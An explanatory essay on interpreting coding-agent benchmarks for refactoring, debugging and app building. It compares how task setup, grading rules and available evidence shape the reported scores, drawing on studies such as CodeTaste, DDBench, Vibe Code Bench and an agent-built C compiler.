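These four benchmarks differ in too many ways for their scores to show how much performance depends on the request. *CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) varies only the request. It uses 100 large refactoring commits from 87 repositories in six programming languages. The human patches change 91.5 files and 2,605 lines on average. By the researchers' count, the average SWE-Refactor task changes 1.1 files and 52 lines.

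For each commit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a detailed description of what the human developers had done. Agents on the "instructed track" received this description, which averaged 1,921 characters. Agents on the "open track" received only an area to improve, in 38 characters on average, about the length of "Improve how the program handles dates". The researchers read all the short requests to check that none revealed the developers' solution.

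They then scored each patch on its alignment with the human refactoring:

alignment = (1 if the tests show no major regression, otherwise 0) × (rules satisfied / all rules)

Each project's test suite ran five times on the original code and five times on the human's version, because some tests give inconsistent results. The agent's version has to pass at least as many tests as the lowest pass count in those runs, and fail no more than the highest failure count.

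The rules describe patterns that a program can look for in the code. Some describe old patterns that the human removed, and others describe new ones that the human introduced. On average, a task has about 63 rules for old patterns and 18 for new ones.

Suppose the library's programmer replaced date calculations in eight places with calls to one date module. There might be eight rules for the old calculations and two for the new calls. An agent that makes the same change but misses one place satisfies nine of the ten rules, so its alignment is 0.9, or zero if it breaks the tests. An agent that does nothing also gets zero, because the original code fails every rule.

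GPT-5.2 had the highest alignment on both tracks. The table gives its average over the 100 tasks.

| What GPT-5.2 received and did | Alignment (%) |
|---|---|
| Detailed description | 69.6 |
| Short focus area, started work directly | 7.9 |
| Short focus area, wrote a plan first | 15.1 |
| Short focus area, wrote several plans, and a judge who knew the human's solution chose the closest | 20.6 |

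With the detailed description, GPT-5.2 satisfied 89 percent of the rules and avoided major test regressions on 76 percent of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 satisfied 67 percent of the rules but avoided major regressions on only 43 percent of the tasks, which reduced its alignment to 32.1 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often ran search-and-replace commands across the repository, while GPT-5.2 made individual edits. This careful approach was expensive. GPT-5.2 reached the 11-dollar spending limit on 14 tasks and had to stop, so its score might have been higher with a larger budget.

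On the open track, GPT-5.2 seldom broke the tests, but it scored low because its changes seldom matched the human's. Citing the 7.9 percent as evidence that AI fails at 92 percent of refactoring when left to decide for itself would therefore deflate its ability. If the library's agent had given the date variables clearer names and left the calculations where they were, it might have satisfied none of the ten rules and still improved the program.

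Thillen and colleagues acknowledge that alignment does not capture every valid refactoring, and they do not know how high a human could score. An agent's 7.9 percent is not a bad result if a second experienced programmer, working from the same 38 characters, would satisfy only 15 percent of the rules, but it is very bad if that programmer would satisfy 70 percent.

The way the researchers made the rules also favours the instructed track. The agent that wrote the rules was given the same detailed description as the instructed agents, so those agents had information about what the rules were likely to cover. To limit this bias, the researchers used a language model to remove rules that enforced arbitrary choices, such as the exact name of a new class. The model's decisions matched a human expert's on 80 percent of a small sample.

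Even so, different but equally good choices cannot explain all of the gap. Thillen and colleagues examined some of the open-track patches by GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found clear failures. An agent might fix a typo in a class name and ignore the rest of the area it was supposed to improve. It might add a workaround to avoid updating hundreds of files, or work on an unrelated part of the system. When GPT-5.2 had to write a plan first, its patches became two to three times as large and its alignment nearly doubled, so it could evidently make larger changes than it attempted without a plan.

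If a team asks an agent to clean up an old codebase, the 69.6 percent figure would overestimate how often the agent does what the team had in mind, because somebody must first decide what the refactoring should be and write it down in detail.

### Whether refactoring has to make code faster

Wang and colleagues require the code to run faster afterwards, which Fowler's definition does not mention. The agent has to speed up code in its existing language in half of the 60 tasks and rewrite code in another language in the other half. Six models each attempted every task three times, for a total of 1,080 runs. A run succeeds only if the new code preserves the original's behaviour and is faster on every timed workload by more than the measurement error, which was typically about 7 percent.

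The agents preserved behaviour in 774 runs, or 72 percent. The new code was measurably faster in 329 of those, about 30 percent of all runs. In another 237 the difference in speed was too small to distinguish from measurement error, and in 208 the new code was slower on at least one workload. One agent's version of an image-reading program took about 30 times as long as the original.

Every model preserved behaviour much more often than it both preserved behaviour and increased speed. GPT-6 Astra preserved behaviour in 79.4 percent of its runs and did both in 30.6 percent. The figures were 78.9 and 34.4 percent for Claude Opus 5, and 80.0 and 40.0 percent for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

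Agents that improved code in its original language preserved its behaviour in 86.5 percent of runs but succeeded in only 17.8 percent. Agents that rewrote code in another language preserved its behaviour in about 57 percent of runs but succeeded in 43.1 percent, partly because languages such as Rust and Go usually run faster than the original ones. The overall success rate of 30 percent therefore also depends on Wang and colleagues' decision to include equal numbers of both kinds.

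Wang and colleagues give two reasons for requiring a speed-up. They argue that companies seldom risk changing working code for the sake of style, and do so mainly to make it respond faster or cost less to run. They also point out that a benchmark that checks only behaviour would accept a program that was unchanged or drastically slower.

Their description of why people refactor doesn't fit all the evidence. *Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to classify the purpose of refactoring commits that agents had made in open-source Java projects. Maintainability accounted for 52.5 percent and readability for 28.1 percent. Those commits may not resemble the work of a company with a large computing bill, but they show that plenty of refactoring is done for reasons other than speed.

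A benchmark can solve the problem of unchanged programs without timing anything. Raghavendra and colleagues use a rubric, and Thillen and colleagues use rules about the code.

Refactoring, as Fowler defines it, is meant to make code easier to understand and modify, and faster code is sometimes harder to read. FrontierRefactor requires a speed-up but does not measure readability, so it rejects a clear patch that runs at the old speed and can accept a fast one that is confusing. "Optimization" would be a more accurate label for its tasks. Programmers can still reasonably expect refactoring not to make a program much slower, because users notice when a page takes 30 times as long to load.

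Across the same 1,080 runs, agents succeeded 72 percent of the time if success meant only preserving behaviour, 52 percent if the code also had to be no slower, and 30 percent if it had to be measurably faster. The 52 percent may be slightly too low, since some of the measured slowdowns could have been within the measurement error. None of these figures measures how often the code became easier to understand.

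The success rate is also low partly because the agents weren't told the results of their attempts. In a separate experiment, GPT-6 Astra made three rounds of attempts at 25 tasks and was told the program's speed after each round. Its success rate rose from 16 to 40 percent. A developer who measured the program's speed and reported it to the agent would probably get better results than the single-attempt scores suggest.

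### What agents do in real projects

These benchmarks all use tasks that researchers selected. Horikawa and colleagues instead studied 14,998 commits that agents made to 1,613 open-source projects, all involving Java code. OpenAI's Codex made 89.3 percent of the commits, so the results show little about other agents.

Horikawa and colleagues report that agents explicitly targeted refactoring in 26.1 percent of the commits. They counted a commit if RefactoringMiner found at least one refactoring in it and the message matched one of 87 patterns. Some patterns are specific, such as "refactor" and "cleanup", but others match any word that begins with "add", "fix", "creat" or "chang". If an agent added online renewals to a library's program and renamed a variable along the way, the message "Add online renewals" would be enough for the commit to count. Agents probably set out to refactor in fewer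 than 26.1 percent of the commits.

Agents also refactored without mentioning it. RefactoringMiner found at least one refactoring in 5,789 commits, or 38.6 percent. In 1,882 of these, the commit message matched none of the patterns. By the study's totals, those 1,882 commits contained an average of 4.4 refactorings, compared with 1.8 in the commits that counted as explicit. A few very large commits could account for the difference, but anyone who searched the messages for refactoring would still miss more than half of the refactorings.

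Horikawa and colleagues then sorted the refactorings in the explicit commits into three levels and compared them with figures from earlier research on human developers.

| Level | What changes | Example | Agents (%) | Humans (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Only how a class, method or field appears to other code | Renaming a method | 43.0 | 54.9 |
| Medium | Both that and the code inside | Turning part of a method into a new one | 21.2 | 20.7 |
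| Low | Only the code inside | Renaming a variable | 35.8 | 24.4 |

"High-level" refactoring here includes renaming a method, adding an input to one or changing which other parts of the program may use it, though the term suggests a redesign of the whole program. Renaming "check" to "is_past_due" would be high-level if "check" were a method and low-level if it were a variable, although a code editor could do either in seconds. Moving the library's date comparison into its own method takes more thought than either rename but would be medium-level.

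The levels describe how visible a change is to other code, and they are a poor measure of its size or difficulty. Horikawa and colleagues conclude that agents mostly make local improvements and seldom change a program's architecture. The difference in levels only weakly supports this conclusion, because a high-level change may not involve architecture.

The study's other results support the claim better. Removing duplicated code was the purpose of 1.1 percent of the agents' refactoring commits, compared with 13.7 percent in an earlier survey of human developers. The typical commit also left the number of known design problems unchanged. But a survey answer and a model's classification of a commit are different kinds of evidence, and developers may have asked the agents only for small cleanups.

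Shi and colleagues cite the study as showing that agents "perform only low-level edits", but low-level edits made up 35.8 percent of the agents' refactorings in the study, and high-level refactorings were the largest group.

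## Debugging: from a failing test to an unexplained failure

Debugging, unlike refactoring, starts with a program that doesn't work. It has five steps: noticing the failure, reproducing it, finding the cause, writing a fix, and checking that the failure is gone and nothing else broke. People use "debugging" for the full sequence and for any part of it.

Writing the fix is usually a small part of debugging. According to *A Grounded Theory of Debugging in Professional Software Engineering Practice* (2026), professional developers spent an average of 12 percent of their debugging time reproducing the bug, 57 percent working out what was happening, 13 percent fixing the bug and 18 percent validating the fix. They started from known bugs, so these shares leave out the time spent discovering them.

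Bugs vary in how long they take to fix. Alaboudi and LaToza watched 30 hours of live-streamed work by 11 professional developers for *An Exploratory Study of Debugging Episodes* (2021). Most debugging episodes lasted less than a few minutes and a handful lasted more than 100 minutes, but the long ones took up most of the debugging time.

### What the agent receives

Somebody has already noticed every bug in a benchmark, and the benchmark's makers may also complete some of the later debugging steps, depending on what they give the agent. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) points out that Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from Java projects, includes tests that expose each bug, whereas a SWE-bench task, also based on a real bug, comes with an issue report but no such test. An agent given the Defects4J tests can reproduce a failure with one command. Those tests come from the same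 commits as the fixes, so whoever wrote them probably knew the cause, and the tests may lead an agent towards it.

| What the agent receives | Steps already done | Steps left |
|---|---|---|
| A failing test and the name of the faulty function | Notice, reproduce, most of finding the cause | Fix, check |
| A failing test and the whole repository | Notice, reproduce | Find the cause, fix, check |
| An issue report and the whole repository | Notice, sometimes with instructions for reproducing | Reproduce, find the cause, fix, check |
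| A live system that may be misbehaving | None | All five |

In *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026) asked three agents to do only one step of debugging, finding the cause. They put 610 one-line bugs into 144 solutions to exercises from LeetCode, a website for practising programming. The typical solution had 8 lines for an easy exercise and 19 for a hard one. Each agent received the exercise, which states exactly what the program should do, and a message that the program contained one bug. Without running any code, the agents named the right line 98.2 to 99.9 percent of the time.

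The researchers also rewrote the programs to make them harder to follow and gave the agents an optional debugger, a tool for pausing a program and inspecting its data. The agents used it in at most 6.2 percent of runs. The claim that AI can find bugs just by reading the code is therefore accurate for short programs with exact descriptions, but inflated for a company with 400,000 lines of code whose users can say only that something went wrong.

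### One bug at three levels of information

The library's time-zone bug shows how much the starting information matters. Suppose one branch stays open until nine in the evening, and its server, whose clock runs five hours ahead, sends overdue notices at about seven. If the program starts just before seven, it uses the right date, but if it starts just after, it uses tomorrow's date and sends an overdue notice to everyone with a book due that day. The fix is one line that makes the program use the library's local date.

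At the first level, the programmer receives a failing test that calls the date function with the server's clock at one minute past midnight. The test identifies the function and shows the wrong answer, so the fix might take five minutes.

At the second level, the programmer receives an issue report saying that on 3, 9 and 14 March the east branch sent notices on the due date. The programmer has to find the code that sends notices, see that the date comparison is correct, and think to ask where the date comes from. That might take half a day. The time estimates for SWE-bench Verified belong at this level, because its tasks also start from issue reports.

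At the third level, a few readers have mentioned at the desk that their notices sometimes come early, but nobody has connected the complaints to one branch. The programmer has to collect the dates, spot the pattern, look up when the program started on those evenings, and compare the times with the server's clock. If the bug appears only every week or two, the work could take days, including a lot of waiting.

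Every version needs the same one-line patch. But the third would be almost impossible if a benchmark maker gave the agent the readers' complaints and the repository but not the server's log or clock. The repository doesn't record how the server's clock was set, which an engineer at the library could check directly.

### Scoring the diagnosis separately

Diagnosis means finding the cause of a failure, and repair means changing the program so the failure stops. An agent can stop a failure without understanding it, for example by hiding an error message. It can also get close to the cause and still write the wrong fix.

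*Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) gives examples of the second problem. It examines 12 SWE-bench tasks that no agent had solved, though each needed only a simple patch. The best agents found the right file in all 12, but in 10 they then fixed a symptom instead of the cause or misjudged how much to change. In one task, charts made with matplotlib, a Python library, doubled in resolution when a program reloaded them on certain Macs. The human fix changed three lines in the code that saves charts, while the agent changed four files of the code that displays them. The 10 in 12 figure is not a general failure rate, because the sample included only tasks that every agent had failed.

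A resolve rate can't show whether an agent failed at diagnosis or at repair, so some researchers score diagnosis on its own. Scoring it requires an agreed diagnosis for each bug, and experts tend to agree. *Theory of Troubleshooting* (2026) describes an experiment in which 12 professional engineers located, explained and fixed 27 real bugs. They gave essentially the same explanation for each bug.

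*DISTDEBUG-BENCH* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests diagnosis on distributed systems, which are programs that run on several computers at once. It contains 120 incidents from 11 such systems. In 68 percent of the incidents, the report does not name the faulty method, and in 63 percent it has no usable stack trace (the list of functions that were running when the program failed). The agent receives the report, any logs that came with it, and the code from before the fix. It must name the blocks of code that caused the failure but doesn't have to repair them.

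For the answer key, three people studied each incident and its historical fix, and marked the smallest pieces of code that explain the failure. The typical piece is four lines long, and nearly half of the incidents have more than one. The main score is

block coverage = marked blocks that the agent found / all marked blocks

If an incident has two marked blocks and the agent names three, one of them correct, the agent's coverage is 50 percent. Its precision, the share of its answers that are right, is 33 percent. The table gives averages for four of the 13 models that Jiang and colleagues tested with the same simple agent software.

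| Model | File coverage (%) | Block coverage (%) | Block precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 86.1 | 72.6 | 46.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.5 | 71.8 | 49.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.2 | 70.0 | 37.3 |
| o4-mini | 64.2 | 42.1 | 37.3 |

The 72.6 percent score has a margin of error of about seven points. Finding one block of two earns half credit, so GPT-6 Astra may have fully diagnosed fewer than 72.6 percent of the incidents. More than half of the blocks it named were wrong, so developers who followed its answers would also have to check several pieces of code that didn't cause the incident.

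The score depends heavily on how much the report's author already knew. Among incidents without a stack trace, GPT-6 Astra's coverage was 94.8 percent when the report named a faulty method and 65.6 percent when it named no faulty method, class or file. A company whose users write reports that don't identify the faulty code should expect coverage closer to the lower figure.

One of the hard incidents came from ZooKeeper, a system that keeps shared data consistent across a group of servers. After a restart, one server had data that the others lacked. The incident report discussed at length how the servers elect a leader, so many agents searched the election code and produced a coherent but wrong explanation. The cause was in the shutdown code, which kept old data in memory. In two runs, the same model started with nearly the same searches, but only the run that also searched for "shutdown"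 found the cause. Jiang and colleagues call the agents' habit of sticking to an early explanation "tunnel vision".

An agent could lose credit for a reasonable diagnosis that differs from the answer key. To estimate how often this happened, Jiang and colleagues had two AI models review a sample of the missed blocks. Both reviewers accepted the agent's alternative for 4.5 percent of the sampled blocks. Counting those as correct would raise the average coverage by only 2.3 points.

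Other ways of scoring a diagnosis can be much more generous. In *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), models read incident reports from cloud services and write the likely cause. In one case, a configuration change in the software that distributes traffic among servers had caused file uploads to fail. The model correctly named file upload as the affected part but blamed a generic problem with a "backend service, API, or database". A metric that counts words shared with the correct answer would still give it credit for "file upload" and "users", although that information was already in the report.

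Diagnosis seems to affect repair, though the evidence is thin. In a pilot with six bugs, Jiang and colleagues gave a repair agent a good diagnosis, a bad one or none, with 18 attempts in each condition. The agent edited the faulty code in nine attempts with the good diagnosis, in two with no diagnosis and in none with the bad one. The researchers did not establish how many of these edits fixed the bugs.

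### Repairs that depend on evidence

*DDBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) requires a working repair for each of 60 historical bugs from 13 distributed systems, and a hidden test checks whether the failure is gone. Each agent attempted every bug twice, first with only the code and a description of the symptom, then with one to three short files of evidence as well, such as logs, a stack trace, or notes on suspicious parts of the code. The files did not contain the fix or point directly to it.

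Yan and colleagues sorted the bugs by how much of the system a programmer has to think about. A process is one running program, and a distributed system has many processes. The table gives the average resolve rate of ten models.

| What the diagnosis involves | Bugs | Symptom only (%) | With evidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several processes and the timing of events | 31 | 31.0 | 50.0 |
| Several processes | 15 | 48.0 | 62.7 |
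| One process and the input that triggers the failure | 14 | 67.9 | 77.1 |

On the hardest group, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 51.6 to 64.5 percent when given the evidence, and GPT 5.4 rose from 41.9 to 67.7 percent. GPT 5.4 with the evidence even did better than Opus 4.6 without it. AI companies have since released stronger models, but the comparison between results with and without the evidence is likely to stay useful longer than the scores themselves.

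One ZooKeeper bug in the benchmark shows how missing evidence can make agents look incapable. After a crash, the system gave some data the wrong access permissions. Nine of the ten models failed to fix it, although they searched the relevant code widely. Yan and colleagues then gave them a table of the permissions after the crash, and all ten models fixed the bug. An engineer with access to the affected server could probably have printed that table. Concluding from the first result that nine of the ten models can't debug the problem would understate their ability to find and fix the cause.

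The first score is still useful because gathering evidence is part of debugging. The agents could run commands, so in principle they could have crashed a server themselves and printed the table. The score shows that the nine models did not collect the evidence they needed, but it does not show that they cannot debug the failure.

Evidence can also reduce the number of steps a model needs, even when it doesn't change the result. In a bug from Raft, a library that keeps servers in agreement, part of the program waited forever for another part that had already stopped. The model Kimi K2.5 first took 225 steps and wrote a workaround in the wrong file. When given a list of what each part of the program was waiting for, it restructured the right code in 36 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 fixed the bug both times, in 58 steps without the list and 30 with it.

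More information sometimes makes a model do worse. A bug in Kvrocks, a database, filled the disk because one part of the program got stuck sending data to a slow copy of the database. Claude Opus 4.6 was given an accurate test result showing that disk use had passed 512 MB. It focused on a Kvrocks setting with a default limit of 512 MB, changed some settings, and ran out of time. Without the test result, it had patched the right code in 49 steps. Across the hardest group, adding the evidence turned 72 failures into successes and 13 successes into failures.

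Yan and colleagues did not test the kinds of evidence separately. Some of the 19-point gain on the hardest bugs may come from the notes on suspicious code, which already contain part of the diagnosis, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole gain to logs. Agents also had at most 30 minutes and five dollars per bug. An agent capable of fixing a bug that takes an engineer two days might still need more time or money than that.

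Snorkel AI's Senior SWE-Bench instead favours bugs that are hard to solve by reading code. Its bug tasks come from pull requests that needed significant investigation of the running program, for example with logs, speed measurements, or steps for reproducing the failure. In one bug report, a backlog of database changes grows for hours until someone restarts the system, although nothing crashes and users still get new data.

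That report is short and casual, but its writer had already watched the system long enough to notice that the problem always seems to start after a particular kind of large transaction. The agent doesn't have to find that pattern itself.

In late November 2026, Snorkel AI listed Claude Opus 5.5 first, with 61.8 percent of its attempts passing all the correctness tests. The rate fell to 39.3 percent when patches also had to pass quality checks, such as following the project's conventions and avoiding bloat. GPT-6 Astra scored 60 and 36.8 percent. These scores cover all 100 tasks in the benchmark, including new features, so they don't measure debugging alone.

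Results for individual public tasks suggest that the bug tasks are harder than the rest. On 15 of the 20 bug tasks, no attempt passed both the correctness and the quality checks. The average success rate was about 5 percent on the bug tasks and 15 percent on the 25 tasks that involve designing a feature or a migration. Snorkel AI does not identify the agents behind these rates, and both averages are so far below the leading scores that many of the attempts probably came from weaker models. A success rate of zero doesn't show that every agent failed to fix the bug, because a patch that works but fails the quality checks counts as a failure.

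### Agents on live incidents

Benchmark makers need a known answer, so they choose bugs that somebody has already solved. Jiang and colleagues required a closed report with a fix and enough evidence to diagnose the failure, and only 99 of 4,789 ZooKeeper issues passed their automatic filters. The best evidence about failures that nobody can yet explain therefore comes from agents used in real work, where researchers have less control.

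*Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (Pinto, 2026) follows Claude Code through eight database incidents in ten days, in a system that a large technology company uses to send marketing messages. Pinto, who worked at the company and directed the agent, wanted to know whether the agent was limited by its reasoning or by its access to information.

Five of the incidents depended on concurrency, happening only when many operations ran at the same time. In all five, the agent lacked access to some information about the live system and announced the wrong cause. In four of them, it also made a reasoning error. For the three incidents that didn't depend on concurrency, the agent already had all the information it needed.

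The agent could read and run the code, but a person had to run its queries on the live database. This made it much harder to debug problems with locks, which stop two operations from changing the same data at once. A lock may last only a moment, so it could be gone by the time somebody ran the query. In one incident, the agent wrote a small program to show which operation held a lock, and the team had to release it to the live system to find out.

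In the longest investigation, messages were going out too slowly. The agent rejected six possible causes before it found a limit of five items per pass in a settings file. The file was in the repository, so the agent could have looked there sooner, but it would still have needed live measurements to show that the system was reaching the limit, and it had none.

Pinto concludes that access was a more pervasive limit than reasoning, and the paper's full title includes the words "Access More Than Reasoning". The counts are close, with five incidents involving an access problem and four involving a reasoning error. Pinto took part in the work and was the only person who classified the incidents. About 79 percent of the model calls went to an open-weights DeepSeek model, whose use the company encouraged to save money, and a stronger model might have avoided some of the errors. The study is good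 evidence that missing access can hold an agent back, but it can't show how much a better model would have helped.

The resolve rate for the same eight incidents could be reported as 88 percent, because seven ended with a lasting fix, or as 25 percent, because only two of the agent's first attempts fully held. The higher figure would overstate what the agent can do alone, since people ran queries, recognised wrong explanations and asked for better evidence. The lower figure would understate the agent's ability relative to an engineer's, because an engineer could have logged in to records that the agent could not open.

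*Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with much wider access, which investigates failures in Meta's recommendation and ranking services. It can query live data and uses diagnostic procedures written by the engineers who run each service. It identified the exact cause in 45 percent of the investigations that Meta scored and gave a useful direction in 60 percent. A useful direction might be the right part of the system or a good reason to rule out another explanation. People still decide what to do about the failure.

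Incidents in which engineers used Diviner took about 52 percent less time from detection to mitigation, the point at which the harm stops. Engineers' estimated effort before that point was only about 15 percent lower. Meta did not assign incidents to the agent at random, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of incidents involved.

Ghosh and colleagues argue that investigating an incident is not a coding task, because the evidence changes during the work and no test confirms the answer. They also note that engineers can often stop the harm before anyone knows the exact cause, for example by undoing a recent change. An agent that pointed them to that change would fail a benchmark that gave credit only for exact causes.

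## Building an app: from a working demo to a maintained product

Building an app usually starts with only a description, whereas refactoring and debugging start with an existing program. That leaves no old tests to pass and no reference patch to compare with, so anyone who says that AI "built an app" has to decide when the app counts as built.

Suppose the town library wants an app that lets readers renew loans and pay fines online. The table lists five things "built" could mean, from least to most demanding.

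| What "built" means | In the library's case | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| A page that looks right | A list of loans with a "Renew" button | A screenshot |
| A prototype whose main path works | The button extends one test reader's loan by three weeks | A live demonstration |
| An application that passes defined user workflows | The app also refuses a renewal when somebody else has reserved the book | Tests of every workflow in the specification |
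| A deployed service with accounts, payments and security | Readers log in, pay with real cards and cannot see each other's loans | Use by real readers, and a security review |
| A product that survives months of changes | The library changes its fines twice and the renewals still work | A record of changes, failures and repair costs over those months |

People inflate claims about AI coding ability when they treat a working demo as a product. A library director might watch an app renew one loan on Friday and open it to every reader on Monday, although nobody has tested it with a declined card or a forgotten password. People deflate these claims when they take a product's failure as proof that AI can't make a prototype. A teacher who wants a vocabulary quiz for one lesson might read that an AI-built online shop leaked its customers' addresses and give up on the idea, although the quiz wouldn't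 store any addresses.

### Vibe Code Bench

*Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can build applications that pass defined workflows. Vibe coding means describing software in ordinary language and having an AI write it. The benchmark has 100 specifications for web applications, such as a habit tracker, a parking reservation service and a company tool for approving purchases. GPT-5 drafted the specifications and product managers edited them. The published scores come from 50 of the 100.

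An agent has up to five hours to build each app. A second AI agent then opens the app in a browser and tries between 6 and 23 workflows, each a job that a user would do from start to finish. In a social media app, one workflow is to create an account, post a message, comment on it and sign out. Workflows average between 10 and 11 substeps. An app's score is the share of its workflows that pass, and the benchmark score is the average across all apps.

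At first, a workflow passed if at least 90 percent of its substeps succeeded, so one substep in ten could fail. If the failed substep checked that a renewed loan shows its new due date, the library's renewal workflow would pass even though readers couldn't see when to return their books. A workflow with nine substeps allowed no failures, because eight out of nine is only 89 percent.

On November 23, 2026, Vals AI, which runs the benchmark, changed the rule to require every substep to succeed, according to its *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026). The company also upgraded the testing agent, fixed or removed faulty test steps, and added a second AI model that checks each reported failure against screenshots and other records. It then re-graded the apps that models had already built, and all the scores fell.

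These were the scores of five leading models on December 3, 2026.

| Model | Score (%) | Cost per app |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.5 | $22.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 80.9 | $19.73 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 80.2 | $6.76 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 79.5 | $3.23 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 78.6 | $7.92 |

In March, GPT-5.3-Codex had the best score, 61.8 percent under the 90 percent rule. Since the new grading lowers scores, the rise of 22 points probably understates how much the models have improved. Small gaps near the top mean less because, with only 50 apps, the leading scores in March had standard errors of four to five points.

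### Workflows passed and apps finished

A score of 60 percent could come from 100 apps that each pass six workflows out of ten, or from 60 apps that pass all ten and 40 that pass none. A customer who needed finished apps would get none in the first case and 60 in the second.

Apps built by the five best models that Tran and colleagues tested passed an average of about 56 percent of workflows. Of those 250 apps, only 22 (8.8 percent) passed every workflow, and 32 passed none. One could truthfully report either that AI gets more than half of an app right or that it finishes about one app in eleven.

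Even 22 is more than we would expect if workflows passed or failed independently. The average app has nine or ten workflows, so if each had a 56 percent chance of passing regardless of the others, only about one app in 250 would pass them all. Failures tend to cluster in the same apps, probably because one fault, such as a broken login, can block many workflows.

GPT-5.2 passed 53.5 percent of workflows and produced six flawless apps out of 50, while GPT-5.2-Codex passed 37.9 percent and produced one. GPT-5.2 also used its browser nearly three times as often, mostly, it seems, to test its apps. Across all 16 models, browser use correlated strongly with the score (0.72), though that doesn't prove that more testing would have raised the weaker models' scores.

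Claude Fable 5.2's 83.5 percent workflow pass rate doesn't show how many apps it finished. The share of flawless apps could be zero, if every app failed one or two workflows, or about 83 percent, if all the failures were in a few completely broken apps.

According to *vibench a benchmark on vibe coding*, Claude Opus 4.6 produced a fully correct result on the first try 46 percent of the time on ViBench, and GPT-5.2 did so 42 percent of the time. GPT-5.2's rate on Vibe Code Bench was 12 percent. The two benchmarks use different tasks and graders, and ViBench also tests adding features to existing apps, so neither figure is GPT-5.2's general rate of finishing apps.

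The overall score also depends on the mix of apps. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 71 percent of workflows in apps that needed no outside services, but 30 percent in apps that needed both e-mail and payments. Of the 50 test apps, 37 needed no outside services and only seven needed both. Its overall score of 61.8 percent is therefore too low an estimate for a habit tracker and too high for an online shop. Claude Opus 4.6 came second overall but did better than GPT-5.3-Codex on the seven apps that needed both services, passing 42 percent of workflows. Seven apps are too few to settle which model a shop owner should choose.

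Using a different grader could have changed the apps' scores even more. Tran and colleagues had three people test 18 of the apps by hand. Each pair of testers agreed on 89 to 94 percent of the substeps they both checked. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the official grader at the time, matched the testers' verdicts on 86 percent of substeps, but GPT-5.2 matched them on only 36 percent.

### Security, and builders who do not program

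An app that passes every workflow may still be unsafe to put online. Tran and colleagues did not test security, and their payment service ran in test mode, so it processed no real payments.

Suppose reader 1041 logs in to the library's app and sees a page whose address ends in "1041". If the reader changes the number to 1042 and a neighbour's loans appear, the app has a serious fault. It could still pass every workflow test, because those tests imitate ordinary users, who don't edit the address.

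Workflow tests are better at catching access rules that are too strict than ones that are too loose, because a strict rule stops the user and fails the test, while a loose rule goes undetected unless a substep tries something forbidden. Among the failed workflows in apps that started successfully, 14.8 percent failed because the app blocked something it should have allowed, most often because the agent had set the database's access rules wrongly.

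*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) describes a benchmark, SusVibes, that tests for such faults. Each task is to add a feature that a human programmer once wrote with a security hole and later repaired. The request describes what the feature should do but doesn't mention the risk, since people who vibe code are typically unaware of it. One set of tests checks whether the feature works, and another checks whether it prevents the attack. Programmers got every one of these features wrong at least once, so an agent's failure rate on them doesn't measure how often AI-built features in general are insecure.

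Both benchmarks imitate requests from people who don't program, but agents on Vibe Code Bench also get help that few such people could give. The agents' instructions specify which web frameworks to use, explain how to connect the parts of the app, and remind them to test the running app before submitting it. A non-programmer who typed only the specification into an agent without these instructions might get a worse result. On the other hand, the benchmark gives no credit for a second attempt after feedback. Missing features caused 46.7 percent of the failed workflows in apps that started. People who can't program can often notice a missing button and ask for it, but they would have more trouble noticing that strangers can read the database.

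### A compiler built by 16 agents

Some public demonstrations involve much larger programs than these apps. In early 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler, a program that translates code in the C programming language into instructions a processor can run. The goal was to compile the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system, which programmers usually compile with GCC, a long-established free compiler.

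In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini reports that the agents wrote 100,000 lines of code in two weeks. Their compiler can build the database SQLite, the game Doom, and a working Linux for three families of processors. It passes 99 percent of most compiler test suites. The model time cost just under $20,000, which excludes Carlini's own work. Most of that work went into the tests and other feedback that let the agents check their progress without supervision.

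The agents could also compare their compiler with GCC. When they first tried to compile the Linux kernel, all 16 ran into the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini wrote a test program that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the selected files were probably fine, and if it failed, the agent could narrow down which file was responsible. This let each agent work on a different bug. The library has no finished renewals app to use for this kind of comparison.

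The agents couldn't get the compiler to produce small enough code for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, so it calls GCC for that stage. For the demonstration video, Carlini also used GCC's assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, because the agents' own versions were still buggy. The compiler failed on some projects, and Carlini described it as "not yet a drop-in replacement for a real compiler". Toward the end, new features and bug fixes frequently broke things that had worked.

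Outside tests gave very different impressions of the compiler's quality. *CCC vs GCC* (2026), a summary of one test, reports that CCC compiled every C file in the Linux kernel but that the build failed at linking. That may be compatible with Carlini's success, since Carlini relied on GCC's assembler and linker. SQLite compiled with CCC gave correct results but ran between 737 and 158,000 times slower than SQLite compiled with GCC. In *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler*, Gnanasekaran tested CCC on a program that simulates a simple theoretical computer. All the outputs were correct, and the program ran 2.76 times slower than when compiled by GCC with optimizations on and 12 percent faster than with them off.

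Both speed results could be accurate, because a compiler may handle one program's code much better than another's. Quoting only the factor of 158,000 would make the compiler look useless, while quoting only the 2.76 would make it look nearly ready for everyday use.

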